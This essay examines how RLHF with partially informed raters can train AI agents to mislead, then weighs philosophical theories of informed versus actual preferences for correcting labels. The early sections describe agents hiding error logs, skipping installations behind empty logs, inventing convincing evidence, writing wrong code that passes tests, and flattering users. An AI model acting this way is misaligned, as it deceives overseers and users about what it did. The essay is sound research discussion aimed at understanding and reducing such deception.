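Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for raters who see only part of an agent's work. The rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the work by the return it would then have. Ordinary RLHF treats that judgement as if it were based on what really happened, so it trains the agent to maximise

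J_obs(π) = E[G_B(o)]

where o is what the rater sees when the agent follows policy π, and G_B(o) is the return that the rater, given their beliefs B, expects the agent to have achieved. This is a measure of how good the work looks.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the agent that looks best to raters is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the agent more than they would overestimate the truly best one. In overjustification, the agent gives up some real performance so that raters will underestimate it less. The proof assumes unlimited labels and perfect training, and that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. It doesn't show how large either problem will be.

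In Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview about the research, Emmons illustrates both faults with a child told to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is like sweeping dirt under the couch. Overjustification is like repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room, where his parents are trying to watch television, so that they will see him working. Neither definition requires the agent to understand raters or intend to fool them. Trial and error is enough to produce both faults, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

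Excessive trust and excessive scepticism can produce opposite faults. In one simulation, an agent had to install a software package. The log was empty both when the installation succeeded and when the agent skipped it. When the simulated rater believed that an empty log meant a 90% chance of success, the agent learned to skip the installation. When the rater put the chance at 10%, the agent learned to print a long log that the rater didn't want to read. With a learning method that accounted for the rater's belief, the agent learned to install the package normally in both cases.

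Suppose the database agent can also hide its error messages. A rater who believes the agent succeeds 95% of the time values a change with a clean log at 8.5. If the agent shows its errors, 60% of changes have clean logs and 40% are visible failures worth −20, so the rater values acting at −2.9 on average. Training then favours asking, which is worth 5, despite the rater's excessive trust. But if the agent hides every error, every log is clean and the rater values every change at 8.5, so training favours acting and hiding the failures.

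A rater who knows that only 60% of these clean logs reflect a successful change values them at −2 and still prefers asking. More generally, Lang and colleagues find that apparent and true returns match on average if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. An accurate belief about the agent can therefore protect a rater who can't see all its work, but the belief has to stay accurate as training changes the agent.

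### Whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes the best-known attempt to observe this effect with human evaluators. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried a general reward model trained on public votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They then recruited 35 people, who had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students, who had up to ten minutes to judge each program.

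| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the models' outputs more often, but the models were barely more accurate, if at all. The evaluators didn't seem to be making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators devised, even when it was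 wrong.

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the stories had been cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward models were not given the stories. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess, and the reward models could score its arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

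When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, gave both models the full stories and made some smaller changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but increased from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but cut the stories short as before, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They reran only the story task with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but didn't test how much this affected the results.

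The corrected run is a good reason not to treat the original figures as typical of RLHF. They are still informative about training in which nobody can tell whether an answer is right. A rater judging a long research report without its sources is in a similar position to the original reward model. But a competent developer would at least let the model being trained read those sources, which would make accuracy easier to learn.

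Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations of shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. As they trained chatbots on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the benefit to the simulated user fell, and in shopping it fell below zero. A chatbot trained only on shopping also did worse on general tests of truthfulness than before training. AI models supplied the ratings in all these simulations, so human raters might have resisted some of the exaggeration.

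Deployed systems have shown related behaviour. Lambert describes how GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, validated a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. He explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it overweights support or confidence and underweights accuracy or appropriate doubt. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned from user feedback to mislead people, but they distinguish this from training on labels by paid raters, who may be more careful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that trained models can reinforce users' misconceptions like an echo chamber.

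### From the trained model back to the rater

A more convincing model can also raise raters' estimates of its reliability. Suppose 40 of every 100 changes the database agent makes fail, both before and after training. If raters miss failures at the same rates at which evaluators approved wrong answers in the first row of the table above (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), they notice about 21 failures before training and 12 after. If they estimate the success rate from the failures they notice, their estimate rises from 79% to 88%, although the true rate is still 60%.

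With the values in the database example, acting is worthwhile above 83%, so the same raters would choose asking before this training and acting after it. Their next labels would teach the agent to act without asking. More trust could also lead raters to check less and notice even fewer failures in the next round. None of the experiments described here followed real raters through this whole loop.

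Raters' penalty for hedging could strengthen the loop. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model that has learned not to hedge may therefore seem certain even if it never says it is. Raters who see no hedging have one less reason to lower their estimate of the model's reliability.

Feedback about results can weaken the loop but may not remove its effects quickly. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant, with 25 people recruited for each version. In one version, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. In another, it hedged on five correct answers during those rounds. For the last 30 rounds, its wording matched its accuracy in both versions. In these later rounds, people who had started with the overconfident assistant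 decided correctly whether to rely on it 86% of the time, compared with 98% for those who had started with the underconfident one.

The players learned after every round whether they had decided correctly. Raters often get no such feedback, so they may recover more slowly.

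## Should informed preferences count for more than actual ones?

Even when a developer knows that a false belief changed a rater's label and that the label will affect the trained agent, the developer needs a reason to train on the label the rater would have given with true beliefs instead of the actual one. In the database example the reason seems obvious, because a user whose agent fails at 40% of changes will wish it had asked. Philosophers and economists have argued for more than a century about what the reason is, and some of their answers would justify changing many more labels than others.

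### Getting what you want and being worse off

Most of this argument concerns welfare, or well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Heathwood (2014) sets out the simplest desire theory of welfare in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, on which getting what you want is good for you and wanting something without getting it is bad for you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the popularity of such theories to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure, but economists could infer people's preferences from their choices and treat people as better off when those preferences were satisfied. A developer who trains an agent on raters' choices does something similar.

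The obvious difficulty with relying on actual preferences is that people want things that turn out badly. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, discusses a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river without knowing it is polluted. He gets what he wants and falls ill. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick worried about a related case, in which people strongly desire something but find it worthless once they have it. He compared such things to Dead Sea apples, which turn to dust and ashes in the mouth.

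Sidgwick's solution was to count only the desires a person would have if they knew what they were getting. Later philosophers kept the idea but disagreed about how much the person has to know.

| Philosopher | What the person must know | What that means in the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Sidgwick (1907) | What having the thing would be like, as a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" | How it feels to lose a database, and how it feels to be interrupted |
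| Richard Brandt (1979) | The relevant facts that current science and public evidence can supply, pictured vividly and repeatedly | The agent's test results, but not a fault that nobody could yet have found |
| Peter Railton (1986) | Everything about themselves and their circumstances, with no errors of reasoning | All of this, and whether this particular change will succeed |
| James Griffin (1986) | Accurate information about the options, considered with care | The agent's success rate on databases like this one |

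Railton also changed the question to what the fully informed person would want their actual, uninformed self to want. For example, a person who knows every street doesn't need a map, but would want their lost self to have one.

Full information is a poor standard for labels, even as an ideal. A rater who knew everything would know which changes would fail, and would want the agent to make the 60 in 100 that succeed and ask about the other 40. The agent can't do this because it doesn't know which changes will fail. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, calls such preferences "ideal" and rejects them as a standard. He reserves "informed" for preferences people can form from accurate information and careful thought, and allows the amount of information to vary with the choice. A developer who tells raters the agent's success rate is using a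 standard like Griffin's or Fumagalli's.

### Ends and means

Other philosophers think we don't need hypothetical desires. They count the desires people actually have, but only desires for things wanted for their own sake, which Heathwood calls basic desires. Heathwood might want to turn on his CD player, but only because he wants to hear the Pixies and believes that turning it on will play them. If the player comes on and no music plays, he is no better off.

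A desire that rests on a false belief is usually a desire for a means, so it doesn't count to begin with. Murphy (1999) argues in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a theory of actual desires can therefore deal with mistaken beliefs in a principled way. He even considers whether desires for means exist at all. If they don't, the man with the CD player wanted only the music.

The polluted river case needs a different answer, because the man may want to quench his thirst for its own sake. Heathwood accepts that drinking is good for him in itself. To show this, he compares two versions of the man's life that both end a few minutes after the decision, before any illness. The version in which he drinks is better, because he is no longer thirsty. If both lives continue, the illness frustrates many of his other desires, and the life in which he drank is worse overall. The theory therefore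 gives the right result in this case using only desires the man already has.

The same method works for the database. Heathwood's simplest theory adds up the strengths of all satisfied basic desires and subtracts the strengths of all frustrated ones. Suppose a user's desire for an updated, undamaged database has a strength of 15, and their desire to be left alone has a strength of 2.5.

| What the agent does | Desire for a sound database | Desire to be left alone | Total |
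|---|---|---|---|
| Acts and succeeds | +15 | +2.5 | 17.5 |
| Acts and fails | −15 | +2.5 | −12.5 |
| Asks first | +15 | −2.5 | 12.5 |

Each total is 7.5 higher than the value used for the same outcome in earlier sections (10, −20 and 5), but adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which option is better. Over 100 changes at the true success rate of 60%, acting brings the user 550 and asking brings 1,250, so asking is still better by 7 per change. There is no separate column for the user's wish that the agent act at once, because this user wants that only as a way to get an updated database without being disturbed.

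An informed-desire theory supports having the agent ask, because the user would want it to if they knew that it succeeds 60% of the time. An actual-desire theory also supports this, because asking satisfies more of what the user already wants. A developer can therefore correct for a false belief about the agent's reliability using what people want now and how often the agent succeeds, without deciding what anyone would want under ideal conditions.

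Some people also want a means for its own sake. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* (2023) stays neutral on whether to exclude desires for means, partly because they are hard to tell apart from basic desires. A developer could ask raters whether they would still want the agent to act at once if asking first took no time and the database always survived. Raters who say no wanted immediate action only as a means. Someone who says yes, perhaps because they enjoy watching a machine work unaided, has a basic desire for it, and learning the agent's success rate would not show that desire to be mistaken.

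### Where the theories give different answers

Suppose a benefits office wants an AI system to help with appeals. Raters compare a system that decides each appeal with one that prepares the file and passes it to an official. A correct decision is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. Officials are right 80% of the time, so their decisions are worth 6 on average. The raters believe the first system is right 60% of the time, so they value its decisions at 2. In fact it is right 95% of the time, so its decisions are worth 9.

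One rater, who cares only about whether appeals are decided correctly, picks the official but would pick the system after learning how accurate it is. Both theories support correcting this label, as they do in the database case.

A second rater also wants people to be judged by people, and values that at 5 for its own sake. For this rater the official is worth 11, and even a perfect system would be worth only 10. This rater gives the same label as the first, but learning the true accuracy figure would not change it, so under both theories the developer should leave the label alone.

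The theories imply different answers if further experience would change the second rater's desire. Suppose that after a week of watching officials hurry through files, the rater would no longer care who decides. On a full-information theory, the 5 then doesn't count, and the system is better for the rater by 3. On an actual-desire theory, the 5 still counts because the rater has not had that week and still wants a human to decide, so the official is better by 2.

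Whether the disagreement remains depends on why the week would have this effect. If the rater wanted a human only because they believed humans give each case their full attention, the human was just a means to that attention. Watching the officials would correct a false belief, and an actual-desire theorist could accept the change. The disagreement remains only if the experience wears away a desire that did not depend on any such belief. Murphy sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Heathwood similarly holds that a haircutting gadget someone wants because of a late-night advertisement makes the buyer better off if he is still glad to have it when it arrives.

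New experience can also create desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who can stay as a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He doesn't know what the other two lives are like, so he stays, although he might have been happier outside. A rater who has only received gentle comments on their writing is in a similar position when choosing between a gentle AI editor and a blunt one.

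An actual-desire theorist has a reply to such cases. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. Heathwood's theory requires a person to want a thing while they are getting it, but not beforehand. The person starts wanting pineapple at the first bite, and eating the rest satisfies that desire. If a month with the blunt editor would make the writer want blunt comments, both theories can support spending the month that way.

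The choice between informed and actual preferences matters when a person never comes to have the informed one. Some writers think blunt comments would still be better for someone who would want them if fully informed, even if that person will always hate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that this is a desire theory, because nothing the person wants has been satisfied. A developer can often avoid the question by letting raters use both a blunt editor and a gentler one for a month before they choose. Any taste they acquire is then an actual desire, and the developer doesn't have to guess at it.

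### Whether one person could know enough

Another objection to full-information theories is that nobody could know everything they require. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable because a person comparing whole lives has to know what each one is like to live, and some experiences can't be had in the right way by someone who already knows the others. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what another one would have been like as the first.

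In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern outlines the argument by distinguishing two ways someone might try to learn what different lives are like. They might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but the memories would change how each later life felt. Or they might forget each life before starting the next, but then their judgements at different times could conflict, and it is unclear which one should count.

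Connie Rosati raised two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. Her first is that a fully informed version of a person may care about different things than the actual person does. The informed self needs empathy to understand how much it hurts friends to have their faults pointed out. If the actual person has no empathy, they may have no reason to care what the empathetic self recommends, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order what a chocolate-loving self would choose.

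Rosati also doubts that such an advisor is possible. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of obtuseness, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream, means choosing what sort of person to become. To appreciate both lives fully, someone would have to change so completely from one to the other that they would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Gwern cites Stephen Campbell's argument that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being exact, as our everyday comparisons are, and adds that almost any moral theory would fail if its advisor were never allowed to make a mistake. These replies help full-information theories as accounts of welfare, but they give a developer no way to find out what a fully informed rater would choose.

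The objections are much weaker against theories that require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to knowing everything about one's options, and that Rosati might accept a standard based on what a person is capable of knowing. Murphy rejects informed-desire theories, but he also thought that a modest information requirement might avoid both Rosati's and Sobel's objections.

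Telling a rater that an agent succeeds 60% of the time clearly meets a modest requirement, because the rater can consider the figure alongside everything else they know without their character changing. The objections have more force when raters judge how AI should shape people over many years. For example, raters might compare a programming tutor that writes a beginner's first programs with one that makes the beginner struggle. Nobody can learn to program for the first time twice, so no briefing could give a rater both experiences. A developer can interview people who learned each way, but how they learned partly formed their tastes. There may be no definite answer to what an informed rater would prefer in this case, and a developer who claims to have corrected labels towards that preference is probably supplying its own view.

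### Why information should matter at all

If a thing is good for someone because they desire it, why should it matter what they would desire with better information? David Enoch raises this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005) and compares desires to a watch. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, charging the battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Correcting people's desires with better information likewise seems to assume that some things are good for them whatever they want, which desire theorists deny.

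Enoch grants that informed desires usually give more believable answers than actual ones, but he thinks this is not enough, because one could adjust any number of theories until they gave the answers we wanted. He also argues that we gather information before important decisions because we already assume there is an independent fact about what is best. He makes one exception, for philosophers who admit they are revising the ordinary idea of value.

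Sobel answers that information improves a desire by connecting it to its object. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream might involve cleansing the palate between flavours and varying the order, so that the person tastes each flavour as it is. The tester has no correct answer in mind. What each ice cream tastes like is an independent fact, but the person's liking still settles which flavour is best for them. Similarly, Sobel argues, a desire based on a false picture is in a sense a desire for something else, the option as the person imagines it.

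This fits the database example well. The over-trusting rater chose an agent that acts at once and almost always succeeds, but the developer has no such agent to offer. If the developer trains one that acts at once and fails 40% of the time, and says the rater asked for it, the developer has delivered a different agent under the same description.

Sobel's answer also limits what a developer can justify as informing raters. It gives special standing to facts about the option, including what living with it would be like, but not to facts that merely change a person's mood. A rater who has just read an accurate article about an unrelated plane crash may choose more cautiously, but understands the database agent no better than before.

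Enoch rejected the answer in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In a note that Sobel quotes, he says that the actual-desire theory must also justify counting desires for ends but not desires for means. That justification seems easy to give, because people drop a desire for a means as soon as they learn that it won't bring about the end. The man with the silent CD player doesn't feel that he got part of what he wanted. Leaving out such desires follows his own view of what matters to him, and requires no claim about what he would want under other conditions.

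### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Economists have had a similar argument about mistakes of reasoning. Behavioural economists have found that people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. Some treat the affected choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the error. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this practice, which it calls "preference purification", a term taken from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

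One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students said how much money they would accept in place of a mug. Others were given the mug first and said how much they would sell it for. Both groups would leave with either the mug or the money. The median value was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Nobody thinks that being handed a mug is a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, so at least one of these values is wrong. But we can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

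An economist who wants to "purify" these values has to assume that each student had a stable value for the mug and that the experiment distorted it. Infante and colleagues say this amounts to picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economist treats the inner agent's wishes as the person's true ones, but nobody has explained this agent's psychology or given evidence that it exists.

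They accept that some mistakes are clear. In some energy markets, suppliers sell the same gas or electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest one. Since almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, it is reasonable to call this a mistake. Price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs, but there is no such ranking for a choice between an apple and a Mars bar.

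The over-trusting rater's mistake is much more like the energy customer's. Anyone with the agent's records can count its failures, and nearly everyone wants their database to survive. Other influences on labels are more like the mug example. Suppose an agent succeeds 85% of the time, so the choice between acting and asking is close. Perhaps 70% of raters choose acting if they read that it "succeeds 85 times in 100", but only 50% do if they read that it "fails 15 times in 100". Both groups have the same true information, and there is nothing more to tell them about the agent. A developer who called either figure the informed preference would be doing what Infante and colleagues object to.

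Fumagalli defends informed preferences against this criticism. He argues that economists can say which preferences count without assuming that anything inside the person already holds them. They can set conditions, such as accurate information and consistency, and check whether a preference meets them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also defends purification without an inner agent. It defines rationality by how a person's preferences fit together, regardless of how the person reasoned.

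As an illustration, Fumagalli uses a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with irrelevant details, they leave open which option is better unless they can show that one of the choices was a mistake. In Bernheim's later account, a choice is a mistake if it depends on a description of the options that conflicts with the available information, and the person would have chosen differently without that misdescription.

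For a student who values a mug at $3.12 in one setting and $7.12 in the other, this method gives a range. The student is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $8 than with the mug, but the method does not rank the mug against $5. For the agent that succeeds 85% of the time, the developer would likewise report only that between 50% and 70% of informed raters favour acting. If a rater believes an agent succeeds 95% of the time when the records show 60%, the rater's label meets Bernheim's definition of a mistake, so the method allows a correction.

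A weaker argument of Fumagalli's is that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones. To know this, we need a measure of payoffs that is independent of the informed preferences, and Enoch would ask where it comes from. This problem matters little for the database, where people's existing desires supply the measure, but it matters more when a developer wants to use informed preferences to decide what people should care about.

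The two sides disagree less about raters' beliefs than their titles suggest. Infante and colleagues mainly discuss people who have the facts and still choose inconsistently, while Fumagalli mainly defends cases where evidence can narrow down what people want. Neither position rules out correcting a factual error about how often an agent fails, and neither gives a developer much support for "correcting" a preference that changes only with the wording.

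### What is good for people and who may act on it

A person can agree that asking is better for the user and still deny that the developer may impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone could hold very demanding views about which lives are good and still oppose all interference with people's choices. Hausman supports using purified preferences to measure welfare but has serious reservations about government "nudges", which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented.

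Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Infante and colleagues compare two kinds. A parent who limits a small child's chocolate overrides a real desire, because the child isn't mistaken about enjoying chocolate. A policy-maker who claims to be correcting a mistake can present the interference as helping people get what they already want. The second description sounds better, so it is tempting to apply it to cases of the first kind.

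A developer faces the same temptation when users choose their own settings. Suppose a user learns that the agent fails at 40% of changes, understands the figure, and still turns the questions off. The developer may think this unwise, but it can no longer claim to be correcting a false belief. If it keeps the questions on for the user's own good, it is acting like the parent. If the database held other people's medical records, the developer would have a different reason to keep the questions on, because the risk would fall on patients who had not chosen it.

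A desire can also be fully informed and still deserve no help. Heathwood discusses a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer. Heathwood accepts that the terrorist is well off while he succeeds, and says this is part of what makes the case outrageous. It doesn't follow that anyone ought to let the terrorist continue. A developer that corrects every false belief behind a set of labels has learned more about what people want, but still has to decide which of those wants its model should serve.

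Correcting a training label interferes less with the rater than overriding a setting does with the user. The rater has already done the work and been paid, and will probably never use the agent. The people affected are the users, who never saw the comparison. This makes it hard to call the correction paternalistic towards raters, but it also raises doubt about whether raters' desires were the right thing to consider in the first place.

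### Labels as testimony

Desire theories concern what is good for the person who has the desire. A rater choosing between two ways of changing a database doesn't own the database, and so won't lose data if the agent fails or time if it asks. At most, the rater has a desire about how a stranger's life should go.

Such desires are awkward for desire theories anyway. In an example from Derek Parfit, a traveller meets a seriously ill stranger on a train and wants her to recover. Years later she does, but the traveller never hears of it. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes the traveller's own life go better. Heathwood defends the actual-desire theory against many other objections, but thinks it is probably false because of cases like this one. A rater may have similar hopes for an unknown user, but the reason to fulfil them is that doing so would be good for the user.

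A label of this kind is closer to testimony, because the rater is reporting that one option would be better for the person the agent serves. Fumagalli describes a similar view of welfare in economics, which he takes from Hausman and Michael McPherson. On their evidential account, people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them, rather than satisfying those preferences being what makes them better off. This holds only if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Raters have to be trying to benefit the user and be good judges of what the user needs.

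Our reasons for correcting testimony differ from the reasons we would need for correcting a desire. Suppose a neighbour tells the police that a shop was open at nine because its lights were on, and the police find that a timer controls the lights. They stop believing that the shop was open, since they have better evidence on that point than he did, but they have no reason to doubt that the lights were on. They don't need to ask what he would say under ideal conditions, or whether his informed self has authority over his actual one.

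The over-trusting rater's label also depends on both a belief that the agent will almost certainly succeed and a judgement about how a user would weigh a damaged database against an interruption. The developer knows more than the rater about the agent's success rate, but may know less about what matters to the user, especially if the rater has run a shop and the developer's staff have not. The developer is therefore justified in correcting the success rate and keeping the rater's judgement of what matters, but it can't separate the two from a single label.

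Treating labels as testimony changes how much weight a developer should give raters' own tastes. In an earlier example, sixty raters in a hundred over-trusted the agent and also hated being asked questions. If they were choosing an agent for themselves, their dislike would count in full. If they were judging for others, it would count only as evidence of how users feel. It would be fairly good evidence if the raters had been recruited to match the users. But if they disliked questions because they are paid by the task and lose money with every pause, the developer could learn almost nothing from their dislike about what shop owners want. The developer could then ignore it without wronging anyone, although ignoring a user's dislike of questions would be a real loss to that user.

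Testimony, unlike a desire, can also be careless. A rater who approves a change without reading it, because reading it isn't worth the effort, has not given an honest report of what would be best for the user. The developer has grounds to discard that label even if the rater's beliefs are accurate.

A developer that changes a rater's label should keep the original and record the change as its own inference, just as police who disbelieve a witness can't rewrite his statement. Otherwise it will be attributing to raters something they never said, which is especially troubling when the developer gains from the change.

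Whether a label is a desire or a report depends partly on the instructions. HelpSteer3's raters followed written guidelines on correctness and clarity, so their labels were reports. Community Alignment's raters followed their own preferences, which makes their labels much closer to desires, and those who use AI chatbots will be affected by the results. Someone who rates a reply in the middle of their own conversation is also expressing what they want, though they may be wrong about whether the reply is accurate. Under many instructions, raters just pick the "better" output and must decide for themselves whose point of view to take. A developer could add a line telling raters whether to choose for themselves or for a described user, and would then know which kind of correction it has to justify.

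If a developer has promised to follow a representative group's decision, a label works like a vote. Having better evidence about the agent doesn't entitle the developer to change the group's choices, just as an election official may not alter the ballot of a voter who misunderstood a tax policy. The developer may give everyone in the group accurate information before they choose, as the official may send every voter a leaflet. If it learns afterwards that most of the group was wrong about the agent's success rate, it can publish the correct figure and ask them to vote again.
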